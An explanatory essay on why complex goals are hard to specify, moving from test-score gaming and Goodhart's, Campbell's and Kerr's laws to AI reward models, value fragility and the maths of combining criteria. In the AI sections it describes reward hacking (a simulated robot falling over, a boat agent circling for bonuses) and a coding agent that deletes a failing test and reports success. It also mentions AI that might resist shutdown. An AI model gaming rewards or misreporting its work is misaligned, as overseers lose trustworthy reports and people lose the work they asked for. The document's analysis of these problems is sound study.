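# Why complex goals are hard to specify exactly, and how proxy measures get gamed

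## Goals, measures and the difference between them

Specifying a goal means stating what would count as a good outcome clearly enough for someone else, or a machine, to work towards it. This is easy for a narrow job such as a thermostat's, which needs only one number. But a school, a hospital or a piece of software can be good or bad in many respects, and nobody has written all of them down. So people use proxy measures such as exam results, waiting times and customer ratings. A proxy can be informative for years and then become uninformative once someone's pay, or a machine's training, depends on it. Economists, psychologists and management scholars were describing this pattern by the 1970s. It matters again in artificial intelligence because developers shape much of a system's behaviour by training it to score well on some measure.

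### A school and its test scores

Suppose a school district wants its children to be well educated. The district is the *principal* in the economist's sense, the person or organisation that wants something done and hands the work to another, in this case the schools. Its *true objective* is everything it cares about in the outcome, whether or not anyone has stated it. It wants children to be able to do arithmetic, cope with an unfamiliar problem, enjoy a book and get on with each other. Each way in which the outcome can be better or worse is a *criterion*. The district cannot directly observe how well children do on most of these criteria, so it buys a standardised test. The score becomes its *proxy*, a measure it uses in place of the true objective.

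The test works well while little depends on the scores. It contains a few dozen of the thousands of questions an examiner could ask, much as an opinion poll samples a small number of voters. Children who know a lot of mathematics tend to get the sampled questions right, and under ordinary teaching few children get them right for any other reason. Then the district starts to publish the scores school by school, or to threaten weak schools with closure. Teachers can now raise the score by teaching more mathematics or by teaching more of what this particular test contains, and the second usually takes less effort. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard a process searches for outcomes that score well on the proxy. *Overoptimisation* occurs when the search goes past the point where the true objective starts to fall.

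Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, measured this in one large, poor, urban district in the United States. They used grade equivalents, a scale on which 3.7 is the score of an average third-grader in spring and each tenth is about a month of schooling. In 1986, the last year of the district's old test, the median school scored 4.25 in third-grade mathematics. The district switched tests the next year, and the median fell to 3.7. By 1990 it had risen to 4.3, an apparent recovery. The researchers then gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The median school scored 3.83, about four months below the 1986 median. After adjusting for the old test's easier norms, they found a gap of about six months between the two tests in the same year.

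Low effort on a test without consequences is an unlikely explanation. The researchers checked this by giving other pupils a second version of the district's current test, also without consequences, and the scores came within a month of the official ones. This result also suggests that the pupils had not simply memorised that year's questions, although a little extra practice could have hidden either effect. They seem to have learned this kind of test, with its format and selection of topics. On a different test, which covered the same content partly through open-ended questions, pupils scored seven months lower in mathematics, even after the researchers corrected for its greater difficulty.

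These findings were preliminary and came from one grade in one district, and the reading results were different. In reading, the median school did about equally well on the old and new tests in 1990, but scores on the new test had barely risen since its introduction, so there was little gain that could have been specific to that test. The fall in mathematics from 4.25 to 3.83 also doesn't necessarily mean that children knew less than before, because years of familiarity with the old test may have raised the 1986 figure too.

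Chicago went further in the mid-1990s and made promotion in three grades, and the fate of weak schools, depend on one multiple-choice test. Brian Jacob's *High Stakes in Chicago*, published in Education Next, found that by 2000 scores were above what earlier trends predicted, by about 0.3 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.2 in reading. Comparable cities without such a policy had no similar rise. On a state test without these consequences, third- and sixth-graders' scores showed no clear change of trend when the policy began. Jacob did not call the gains fake, because the two tests covered somewhat different skills, pupils may have stopped trying on the state test once it no longer mattered, and state scores were still rising. The gains were larger on number concepts (7.1 percentage points) and computation (6.8) than on problem-solving (4.3). Jacob argued that children who get better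 at computation have still learned something, even if the improvement doesn't carry over to other tests. Rewarding a proxy can therefore do some good even as it makes the proxy a much less useful measure.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Kerr

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by measures of the total amount of money in the economy, because in past data these had moved steadily with incomes and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, noticed that the breakdown was usually worst for whichever measure the central bank had picked as its target. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) restates Goodhart's law as the claim that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once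 pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. In a first-person account in Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes it as a throwaway line for a conference in Sydney, based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Goodhart attributed much of the British breakdown to a reform that encouraged banks to compete for deposits by paying more interest. People then held money for new reasons, and an equation that economists had fitted to their earlier behavior stopped working without anyone having to cheat.

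Hennessy and Goodhart later turned the remark into a small model. A lender, for example, might fit a scoring formula to past borrowers who had no reason to fake anything, and then publish it. A future applicant can inflate input *j* by an amount *a*, at a cost of (*c*/2)·*a*², where *c* reflects how costly that input is to fake. If the formula gives the input a weight of *β*, each unit of faking adds *β* to the score, so the applicant stops at *a* = *β*/*c*. This inflates the score by *β*²/*c*, and the total error is the sum over all inputs. If *β* = 2 and *c* = 4, for instance, the applicant inflates the input by half a unit and the score by one. The inputs that predicted best in the old data carry the largest weights, so applicants fake them the most, and the resulting error grows with the square of the weight.

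In this simple version, the lender can subtract the same amount from everyone's score and predict as well as before, though applicants still waste effort on faking. This works only if faking is equally hard for everyone and the lender knows how hard it is. In the district that Koretz and colleagues studied, subtracting the same amount from every school's score could not have put the schools in the right order, because the gap between the rewarded test and the old one varied too much. One school scored more than three years lower on the old test, five of the 36 scored at least a year lower, and five scored slightly higher.

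The most quoted wording is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". According to FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, the remark concerned examination performance. Goodhart's original statement was about a relationship between two quantities and included the hedge "tend to". Strathern's version covers any measure and drops the hedge, which makes it too strong if taken literally, as Chicago suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, remark that people have stretched the term until its meaning is perhaps ambiguous, and they separate several mechanisms that it covers.

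Manheim (2020) notes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, reached a similar idea before Goodhart and independently of him. Campbell's law has two parts. The more a society uses a number to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more the number will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second part goes beyond Goodhart's law. One of Campbell's examples is the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Under pressure to raise it, some departments failed to record complaints they could not solve, which made the rate inaccurate. Some also corrupted the justice process itself by offering burglars lighter sentences for confessing to more unsolved burglaries, possibly including ones they had not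 committed. Campbell admitted that most of this evidence was anecdotal. He limited the law to social indicators and claimed certainty only for the United States.

Steven Kerr, a management scholar, described a different problem in a 1975 paper, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Organisations often reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another, and they get the behaviour they reward. Universities, for instance, hope for good teaching but promote people for publications, so a sensible lecturer concentrates on publishing. This can happen without any statistical relationship collapsing, because the reward was aimed at the wrong thing from the start. Kerr's example is still relevant. HEPI's *When university metrics backfire* (2026), from a British higher-education think tank, describes academics who manage their publication portfolios, bargain over promotion criteria and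 tune their teaching indicators, some of them just to survive in a demanding system.

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that an organisation often has to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can then be sensible. In their example, a police department may need its officers to do practical work that resembles social work. This fairly limits where the word "folly" applies, but it relies on employees who can tell what the organisation hopes for as well as what it rewards, and who give some weight to the hoped-for goal.

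Kerr's problem and Goodhart's also differ in how a principal might catch them. A careful reader of the promotion rules could spot a reward for the wrong thing before anyone acted on it. Goodhart's problem does not appear in the records, because they date from before there was pressure to score well on the measure. A district that checked its test against pupils' real knowledge before the stakes went up would have correctly concluded that the test was a good measure at the time.

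### How an AI system receives a goal

An AI system such as a chatbot or a coding agent (a system that writes and runs programs by itself) gets its goals from what it learned earlier and from the written instructions a developer or user gives it at the time of use. An instruction is already a proxy. For example, "make the failing tests pass" stands in for "repair the program without breaking anything else or making a mess". How sensibly the system fills in what the instruction leaves out depends on its earlier learning.

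In *reinforcement learning*, developers train a system by having it attempt a task, often many times, with some randomness in its choices. A program or another model gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the system's internal settings to make the choices that led to high rewards more likely, and the process repeats. If *R*(*x*) is the reward for an outcome *x*, and *V*(*x*) is how good *x* is by the true objective, training pushes up the average of *R*. The calculation doesn't include *V*, so *V* affects the result only to the extent that the developers managed to build it into *R*.

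The reward can come from a reward model, a verifier or a rubric. A *reward model* is a second AI system that developers train to predict human judgements, typically by showing it pairs of answers along with the one that people preferred. Its score is the reward, so the system being trained learns to produce what the reward model predicts people would like. A *verifier* checks an output and decides its reward, for example by running a program against a set of tests or comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. A verifier can be very reliable about what it checks, but its reward doesn't reflect anything else, such as whether anyone could maintain the program afterwards. A *rubric* is a written list of weighted criteria. For a medical question, it might give five points for naming a dangerous drug interaction and two for advising a visit to a doctor. A grading model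 marks the answer against each item and adds up the points, so anything the list omits earns nothing.

*Reward hacking*, or specification gaming, means scoring well on the proxy without achieving what it was meant to measure. TDWI's *Goodhart's Law and AI* (2026) gives two well-known cases. Researchers rewarded a simulated robot for moving quickly, and it learned to make itself very tall and fall over, which covered distance faster than walking. In a boat-racing game, an agent went round in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race. Neither case required a programming error. The reward formulas counted falling as speed and bonuses as success, and training made the highest-scoring behaviour more common.

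A teacher who drills pupils for the test still knows what the district meant by "well educated", and may care about it enough to hold back. The comparison with schools fails here because the training algorithm uses only the reward. The system it trains may well learn a great deal about what people want, but during training that knowledge affects its behaviour only in ways that the reward does not penalise.

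### Three places where a goal can go wrong

When a system does something its principal did not want, the fault can lie in the answer to any of these questions:

- Can anyone write the goal down? The district might be unable to say in full what a good education is, however long it tried.
- Does the written version survive optimisation? A test can be a fair summary of mathematical knowledge until teachers work to raise the score.
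- Does the trained system pursue the written goal at all? A system may pick up some other aim that happened to earn the same reward in every situation it met in training, and follow that aim once the situation changes.

MIT's *Week 2*, a syllabus for a course on AI alignment, uses "outer alignment" for the problem of getting AI systems to optimise for what people care about and not for "an imperfect stand-in". This includes both writing the goal down and making sure it still holds when a system optimises for it, which are the main subject here. Researchers usually call the remaining problem, a system that has learned some other aim, inner alignment. The two problems can be hard to tell apart from a system's behaviour. If a coding agent deletes a failing test and reports success, the reward may have favoured doing that, or the agent may have learned a habit in training that the reward was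 not meant to teach.

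## Why a full description of a good outcome is so long

A school district can't be expected to write down everything a good education involves, because the goal is broad and disputed. Goals that sound much simpler are also hard to write down in full. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) illustrates this with a wish that seems to need only one sentence. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, but the story is about an imaginary device with no intelligence.

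### The Outcome Pump

The device, called the Outcome Pump, contains a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, so the user only experiences a future in which it occurs. The user can also express degrees of preference by giving each outcome its own reset probability. If a coin toss has a 99% chance of a reset on heads and a 1% chance on tails, the odds of tails rise from 1:1 to 99:1. In general, if an outcome *x* would normally happen with probability *p*(*x*) and has a reset probability of *r*(*x*), its final probability is proportional to *p*(*x*) × (1 − *r*(*x*)).

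In the story, the user's elderly mother is inside a burning building, and the user is in a wheelchair and can't go in after her. The device does not take instructions in English, so the user identifies the mother with a photograph and makes the reset probability fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air. The device has an emergency Regret Button, and any future in which the user presses it has a reset probability close to 1. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes them. This is an excellent outcome by the device's settings, because the mother is far from the building and nobody has pressed the button.

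Some invented numbers show how the device can make the explosion more likely than an ordinary rescue. Suppose that, without the device, a rescue that leaves her 20 metres away is a thousand times more likely than an explosion that throws her 100 metres. If the settings make the device a million times more likely to keep the explosion than the rescue, the explosion becomes a thousand times more likely than the rescue. If they make it only ten times more likely to keep the explosion, the rescue is still a hundred times more likely. The steepness of the settings is the optimisation pressure. The badly chosen goal does little harm until that pressure is high enough to make the explosion, which kills two people, the likely result.

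Yudkowsky then has the user add a rule against outcomes that scatter the building's materials over a large volume. This time the mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user could also forbid falls, collapsing walls, and having someone carry out her body after the fire is out, but there would still be other ways to get her out dead.

The user failed to rule out the explosion because it never came to mind. Someone planning a rescue thinks about ladders and firefighters and doesn't consider horrifying plans, so the wish sounds much safer than it is. Yudkowsky gives the example of some early biologists who expected that selection for small populations would lead animals to restrain their own breeding. They had thought only of the solution they would have chosen themselves. When researchers enforced this kind of selection in the laboratory, the animals turned to cannibalism,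 especially of immature females.

Thinking harder about what might go wrong helps less than one might hope, because each patch records only the verdict on one event and leaves out the reasoning behind it. A person rejects a plan to blow up a building with their mother inside because they foresee that she would die and don't want that, not because their brain stores a statement that the plan is a bad idea. Yudkowsky compares patching to teaching a machine arithmetic by entering individual facts, such as 15 + 15 = 30 and 15 + 16 = 31, without giving it the rule for addition. Such a list gets very long. If outcomes differed in just 30 yes-or-no respects, there would be more than a billion combinations to judge.

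A better patch would state what the user cares about instead of an event to avoid. "She must be alive and unhurt an hour from now" rules out the explosion, the fall, and many other disasters. The length of the full description then depends on how many such criteria there are and how many of them can be derived from a few others.

### A finite but long description

Yudkowsky argues that a good outcome depends on a great many things. The user wants the mother to live, but also to be healthy, to avoid trauma and to stay in touch with the people she knows. Most people would accept the death of the family dog if it saved her, though they would rather avoid it. They would not trade another person's life for hers, but they might be less sure if that person were a convicted murderer, or if the murderer died trying to save her. It might also matter if she had a terminal illness and only eighteen months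 to live.

The formal version of the claim uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that produces a given object. Here the object is the complete set of judgements a person would make about possible outcomes. Its complexity is finite because a brain is finite, but Yudkowsky holds that it is still large, and that no goal as simple as happiness or reproductive success will generate all those judgements.

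A list by the philosopher William Frankena makes it plausible that a full description of a good outcome would be long. It covers things that people in many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life and consciousness, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, love and friendship, a just distribution of good and bad things, achievement, self-expression, freedom, security, adventure and a good reputation. Several of these would need long definitions of their own. Defining friendship, for instance, would require explaining at length how a real friendship differs from a convincing imitation.

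For most people, no single item on the list explains all the others. Happiness is the usual candidate, because freedom, friendship and knowledge all tend to make people happier. But a powerful agent that wanted only happiness would look for whatever produces the most of it, which might be a drug or a wire in the brain's pleasure centre. Anyone who objects to that outcome values at least one other item on the list apart from the happiness it brings. Some people don't object, so this argument doesn't show that everyone's values must be complex.

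A counting argument also shows that most long strings of bits have no short equivalent. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ descriptions that are at least ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 500 can have such a description. This does not prove that there is no simple formula for human values, which are not random, since evolution and culture produced them and may well have left patterns in them. But anyone who proposes such a formula needs a good reason to expect it to work.

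A description can be short, however, if it refers to something that already contains the information. "Whatever my sister would choose" is five words because the sister's brain holds the rest. Yudkowsky's essay makes a similar allowance for a genie that shares all of the user's criteria. Such a genie would need no list of exclusions, and the user could safely tell it, "I wish for you to do what I should wish for." The argument about length therefore applies to goals that someone writes out from scratch. Length is less of an obstacle if a designer can find, and refer to, something that contains the right judgements.

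### Criteria that people cannot state

People leave some criteria out of a description only because they forget to mention them, and a patient interviewer could draw these out. The user of the Outcome Pump would have agreed at once, if asked, that the mother should survive. *Tacit criteria* are harder, because people recognise them in an outcome but can't state them beforehand. *In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) gives the example of disliking repetition. People get bored when they do the same thing over and over, but breathing doesn't bore them, and nobody would want it to. "Avoid repetition" is therefore the wrong rule, and most people would struggle to write down the right one even though they apply it every day. Much of what makes an explanation clear or a joke funny is probably tacit too.

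People can label example outcomes as good or bad without explaining why, and a system can learn from the labels, but the examples only settle the distinctions they contain. Suppose that in every rescue in the data, the people who ended up furthest from the fire were also the safest. A system could learn to value either distance or safety, and both would fit the data equally well. Adding a case in which someone is far from the fire but dead would separate the two, but somebody has to think of including it.

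### How much one omission costs

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that leaving just one thing out of a description of human values would, in some cases, lose nearly everything of value. Other long descriptions can be less sensitive to mistakes. For example, a telephone directory with one missing entry is almost as useful as a complete one.

The main example is again boredom. A mind that had almost every human value except the wish for variety, and that controlled the whole future, might work out the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Yudkowsky adds a mind that wants the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but doesn't care whether the discovery or the friend is real. A third mind has every human value except concern for conscious experience, and fills the universe with achievements that nobody is there to enjoy, although Yudkowsky doesn't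 know whether such a mind is possible. The claim is that several omissions would each be ruinous, though others might not be.

Yudkowsky argues that a mind can succeed without getting bored. It has to try new things to avoid missing better options, but this takes only a limited amount of exploring. Someone who cared only about the quality of dinner would try enough restaurants to find an excellent one and then eat there every night. Evolution happened to give people a taste for novelty for its own sake, and a system with a different origin need not share it.

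All three examples combine a missing value with an enormous amount of optimisation, and it matters which of the two causes the harm. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Joe Carlsmith looked for a general argument behind the examples. Two slightly different sets of values may rank familiar outcomes in nearly the same order, but a powerful optimiser searches a much larger space of mostly unfamiliar outcomes, where the two rankings may be unrelated. If so, the outcome that is best by the slightly wrong values will on average be no better by the right ones than an outcome picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little to anyone.

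Carlsmith, a philosopher, does not find this conclusive, because its supporters still have to explain when and why the two rankings differ. Carlsmith also discusses the researcher Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are very particular ways of being slightly wrong, because boredom, contact with reality and consciousness are unusually important things to leave out. Other small errors might not be as bad, although a theorem on omitted criteria gives conditions under which optimisation does ruin whatever the goal leaves out.

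Carlsmith also applies the argument to people, with uncomfortable results. Some of his friends would be content with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or with happy lives inside a simulation. On Yudkowsky's account, these friends would destroy almost everything worthwhile if they had enough power. Two utilitarians with slightly different definitions of pleasure might each regard the other's ideal universe as worthless. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would create a much better future than this. That could be because human values converge when people reflect on them, which is a strong assumption that nobody has yet defended, or because small differences do less damage than the argument implies.

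The Outcome Pump also suggests that optimization pressure matters a lot. With gentle settings, the bad wish would still most likely have led to an ordinary rescue, and Yudkowsky's warning is about powerful genies, not those that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". How much pressure it takes to cause a disaster depends on how wrong the goal is. Distance from a building has so little to do with a person's welfare that a gas leak is enough to satisfy the goal and harm the person. If the goal had also included the person's survival, health and state of mind, only much stranger events could have satisfied it in a way the user would hate.

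In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), Carlsmith, who was about to start work at the AI developer Anthropic, accepts the fragility claim for AI that has long-term goals of its own. If those goals are even slightly wrong, optimising them extremely hard will produce a roughly worthless world. Carlsmith thinks developers should instead aim for AI that follows instructions and refuses to do certain things, such as resisting shutdown, whatever it might gain by them. These refusals don't have to match human values exactly, as long as they hold up in the situations the system actually meets. Image classifiers, similarly, make some mistakes that no person would make but are still reliable enough for many practical uses.

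Carlsmith acknowledges that this does not entirely avoid the problem of the burning building. A system that also has a strong long-term goal may look for the nearest option its prohibitions don't cover, much as the Outcome Pump got from the explosion to the window. Strange motivations also make it harder to predict how a system will behave in a new situation. Carlsmith is more hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research. But he calls it extremely dangerous to depend on such refusals in AIs that are smarter than humans and have alien motivations.

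### Can a language model supply the missing description?

By 2023 there was a new candidate for something that already contains the right judgements. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, usually grasped what its users meant and gave reasonable answers to moral questions. Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), argued that people at MIRI should conclude from this that specifying human values was easier than they had thought. The dispute that followed is hard to make sense of without separating three abilities:

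- **Understanding a goal** means being able to predict which outcomes people would like. A good swindler understands very well what the victims want.
- **Supplying a usable evaluation** means giving an honest and reliable rating of any outcome that people ask about. A surveyor does this for houses, without having to care who lives in them.
- **Being moved by a goal** means acting to bring it about, as a parent looks after a child when nobody is checking.

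Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and did not claim that GPT-4 was motivated by them. Barnett's argument was about getting usable judgements of outcomes from a model, which Barnett believed MIRI had treated as a hard problem in its own right. A MIRI research agenda had compared recognising human intentions to recognising pictures of cats. Programmers could not plausibly write a rule for either, so a system would have to learn them from data. Nate Soares of MIRI had written in 2016 that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett thought that GPT-4 already came close to an average person's judgement, at least for outcomes described in text. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use the answer as an adequate stand-in for human values.

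In the story of the burning building, this would mean replacing "distance from the centre" with the model's rating of how good the outcome is, all things considered. The model would rate the explosion as terrible even though nobody had thought of explosions, because it is far easier to recognise a disaster than to list every possible one in advance. The model could also apply criteria that no one can put into words, as long as it had picked them up from human writing. Developers already rely on this ability when they state goals in ordinary language, for instance in published statements of how models should behave.

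Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He said the difficulty was getting the right goal into a system's preferences, which is harder when the goal is long and complicated. In May 2024 he added a note to the top of the original essay, explaining that it is about the complexity of human values, which affects what a superintelligence would have to want, not what it could understand. He also pointed out that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI.

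This clears up a common misreading of the essay, but it doesn't answer Barnett, who had asked readers not to take his post as a claim about understanding. A commenter on that post got closer to the real disagreement, in a summary Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate. According to the summary, Yudkowsky's side holds that human values are a small target that a system's motivation won't hit by chance, while Barnett's side holds that very short code can now point to roughly the right target by calling GPT and asking it what is good. Another commenter objected that an instruction to phone a random number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks it would make a powerful AI safe. Others replied that the stranger would be slower and less capable than the AI and would lack context, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and share its knowledge. The model would therefore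 give much better advice than the stranger, but the AI would still have to follow it.

Another comment on the post suggested measuring the complexity of a goal relative to what the system already knows. If *V* stands for human values and *M* for everything the model has learned, this is *K*(*V* | *M*), the length of the shortest program that produces *V* when given *M*. It can be small even when *K*(*V*), the length of a description from scratch, is enormous. This supports Barnett's argument, since human values may now have a short description given what a model knows. But other goals, such as "whatever people would approve of" or "whatever gets a high reward", have equally short descriptions, and which of them a system ends up with depends on its training and can't be inferred from description length.

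Yudkowsky gives another reason for treating knowledge and motivation differently, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes. When a system has a false belief, its predictions fail, so reality "hits back". Nothing comparable corrects a system whose goals fit all the cases in its training but go wrong elsewhere. Developers can partly correct bad goals by penalising the behaviour that results, but only in cases that they include in training and can judge. Carlsmith, writing in 2025, is more hopeful that understanding will carry over into motivation. Natural selection could not have made people want to spread their genes as such, because for most of history nobody had a concept of genetic fitness. A language model learns early what words like "honest" and "helpful" mean, so these concepts are available while training is still shaping its motivation. Carlsmith thinks this makes a model more likely to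 become guided by them, but grants that it could understand them without being guided by them.

Barnett's argument refutes only the idea that someone would have to write out human values by hand. As Barnett puts it, the complexity of value mostly shows that AI needs to learn human values, which reveals little about how hard the rest of the problem is. Yudkowsky's essay is still right about goals that consist of simple physical measurements, and his later replies are right that evaluating outcomes accurately does not make a system pursue the ones it rates highly.

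A model's ratings also have to be more reliable when they are used as the goal. Barnett set the standard at ordinary human judgement and argued, fairly, that Yudkowsky's essay had asked for nothing higher, since it located all the relevant criteria in the user's own brain. But GPT-4 earned its reputation for good judgement on questions that people happened to ask it. If it were connected to something like the Outcome Pump, the device would select outcomes from an immense number because GPT-4 rated them highly, so any outcome it overrated would be more likely to come up.

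## Combining many criteria into one score

Even if a principal lists every criterion and a perfect judge can score any outcome on each, the goal is still not fully specified. Improving the score on one criterion usually lowers the score on another, and the list doesn't specify how much of a loss to accept. Someone also has to decide how low a score can fall before the outcome is unacceptable, and whether doing well on one criterion changes how much another matters.

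### Weighted sums

The usual way to get a single number is a *weighted sum*. If an outcome scores *z*₁, *z*₂, …, *z*ₙ on the criteria, and *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ are fixed weights, the total is

*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ.

A rubric's total is a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion, and the weights set how much of one criterion makes up for a loss in another. If accuracy has a weight of 3 and readability a weight of 1, a report can make up for one lost point of accuracy with three extra points of readability, however inaccurate it already is. A weight's effect also depends on the scale used for scoring. Marking accuracy out of 100 instead of 10, with the same weight, makes it count ten times as much.

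A manager has to choose one of three reports, each scored from 0 to 10 on accuracy and readability. Report A scores (10, 0) because it is entirely correct but nobody can follow it. Report B scores (0, 10) because it is easy to read but wrong throughout. Report C is mediocre on both, at (4, 4). Many managers would pick C because it is the only useful one. But if the scores are combined into a weighted average, with weight *w* on accuracy and 1 − *w* on readability, A gets 10*w*, B gets 10(1 − *w*), and C gets 4 whatever the weights are. The scores for A and B add up to 10, so one of them is always at least 5, and no choice of weights selects C.

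C loses even though no other report is better all round. An option is on the *Pareto front* if no other available option is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. All three reports are on it. *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on an interface for problems with several objectives, uses the standard term *supported* for points on the front that some weighted sum selects. C is unsupported because, on a graph, it lies below the straight line from A to B, which passes through (5, 5). If C had scored (6, 6), it would lie above the line and would win for any *w* between 0.4 and 0.6.

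With positive weights, the winner is always on the Pareto front, but whether every point on the front can win under some choice of weights depends on the front's shape. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), from engineering design, states that this requires the set of achievable scores, together with everything worse than them, to be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Where the front curves inwards, some points cannot win under any weights. If it curves inwards all the way, only the two ends can win, as the lecture notes *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) illustrate. Gradually increasing the weight on accuracy then makes the choice jump from one extreme to the other.

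A single score can still favour balance if the exchange rate between criteria varies. Hedden and Muñoz's *Dimensions of Value* gives the example of adding square roots, so that each extra point on a criterion is worth less than the one before. An option at (49, 49) then scores 7 + 7 = 14 and beats one at (100, 0), which scores 10. By the same formula, report C scores 4, and reports A and B each score about 3.2. But the principal now has to justify the square root, because an exponent of 0.8 instead of 0.5 puts A and B ahead of C again, by about 6.3 to 6.1.

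Developers who train language models on several objectives face the same limits. According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), most studies still reduce the rewards to one score, though not always with fixed weights. One alternative, Tchebycheff scalarisation, minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal. If the ideal is (10, 10) and the weights are equal, the largest shortfall is 10 for A and B but 6 for C, so it selects C. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) changes the weights during training, and in its experiments this reached better trade-offs than fixed weights did, in fewer steps. These methods make more of the front reachable, but the principal still has to choose which point on it to aim for.

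### Minimum requirements and interactions

Some criteria can compensate for each other, as when a hotel's good location makes up for its small rooms. Other criteria act as minimum requirements. A medicine leaflet that gives a fatal dose is unacceptable, however clearly it is written. A manager who required at least 3 on both criteria would be left with only report C. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) applies this idea to language models by maximising one objective while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above set levels. The developer has to choose those levels, and any sharp threshold treats two nearly identical outcomes very differently if they fall on opposite sides of it.

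Absolute priority, which is stricter still, ranks outcomes by the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) cite an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that the laws of nature are whatever best combines simplicity with informativeness. Giving simplicity absolute priority would leave only the truths of logic as laws, while giving it to informativeness would make every fact a law.

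Criteria can also interact. Ruth Chang, a philosopher, has argued that adding pleasure to a life can make it worse by unbalancing it. Suppose one life scores (50, 50) on pleasure and meaning and another scores (100, 50). No formula that always rewards extra pleasure can put the first life ahead. Hedden and Muñoz reply that if balance matters, it should be a criterion. They score it as minus twice the gap between the other two, which gives 0 for the first life and −100 for the second. With equal weights, the totals are then 100 and 50. They treat "too much of a good thing" similarly, judging a latte by how close it comes to the ideal ratio of milk to coffee rather than by the amount of milk. This preserves the principle that improving one criterion and worsening none makes an outcome better, but it lengthens the list of criteria and requires somebody to notice that balance was missing.

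### Letting the criteria vote

A principal who can't defend any particular weights could instead treat each criterion as a vote and prefer the option that wins on most of them, but this may leave no best option. Suppose the ranking of three reports, from best to worst, is X, Y, Z for accuracy; Y, Z, X for readability; and Z, X, Y for brevity. Then X beats Y on two criteria out of three, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so every report loses to another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem for elections in 1785, and in 1954 Kenneth May used it to explain experiments in which individual people's choices between pairs of options formed cycles.

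Other voting rules avoid the circle but run into different trouble. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options meets all of the following conditions, given here with criteria in place of people:

- It works for any combination of rankings.
- It always produces an overall ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- It ranks one option above another if every criterion does.
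- Its verdict on two options depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- No single criterion decides every comparison regardless of the others.

Rankings leave out how much better one option is than another. "X is more accurate than Y" might mean one fewer typo or a correct conclusion instead of a false one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes Amartya Sen's finding that measuring the size of these differences is not enough unless differences on one criterion can also be compared with differences on another. Such comparisons make many rules available, including weighted sums. Arrow's theorem therefore allows an overall score, but it shows that rankings alone can't produce one, and that a principal who refuses to compare accuracy with readability has to give up one of its conditions.

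Verbal grades are a less demanding common scale. Ranking options by their median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, suitably restated, if "good" means the same for every criterion, but a similar impossibility result applies if the standards differ. A median also suits voters better than criteria, because a report graded "excellent" for readability and brevity but "terrible" for accuracy has a median grade of "excellent".

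Another way to avoid the problem relies on a difference between voters and criteria. Susan Hurley pointed out that a voter might have ranked the candidates differently, whereas a moral criterion can rank given options in only one way, so a rule for combining criteria need not cover every possible combination of rankings. This is persuasive for a single decision, but it helps less with a scoring rule written in advance, because that rule must handle whatever options come later, and the criteria could rank those in almost any pattern.

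Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about how to choose between theories using criteria such as accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness. Okasha (2011), in *Theory choice and social choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to the problem and avoided its impossibility result by following Sen in using richer information than rankings alone. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* scores theories on a shared set of verdicts and gets a complete and consistent ranking. But Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, recalls Thomas Kuhn's view that scientists can weigh these criteria differently and be equally rational, so proving that a consistent ranking is possible doesn't settle which one they should use.

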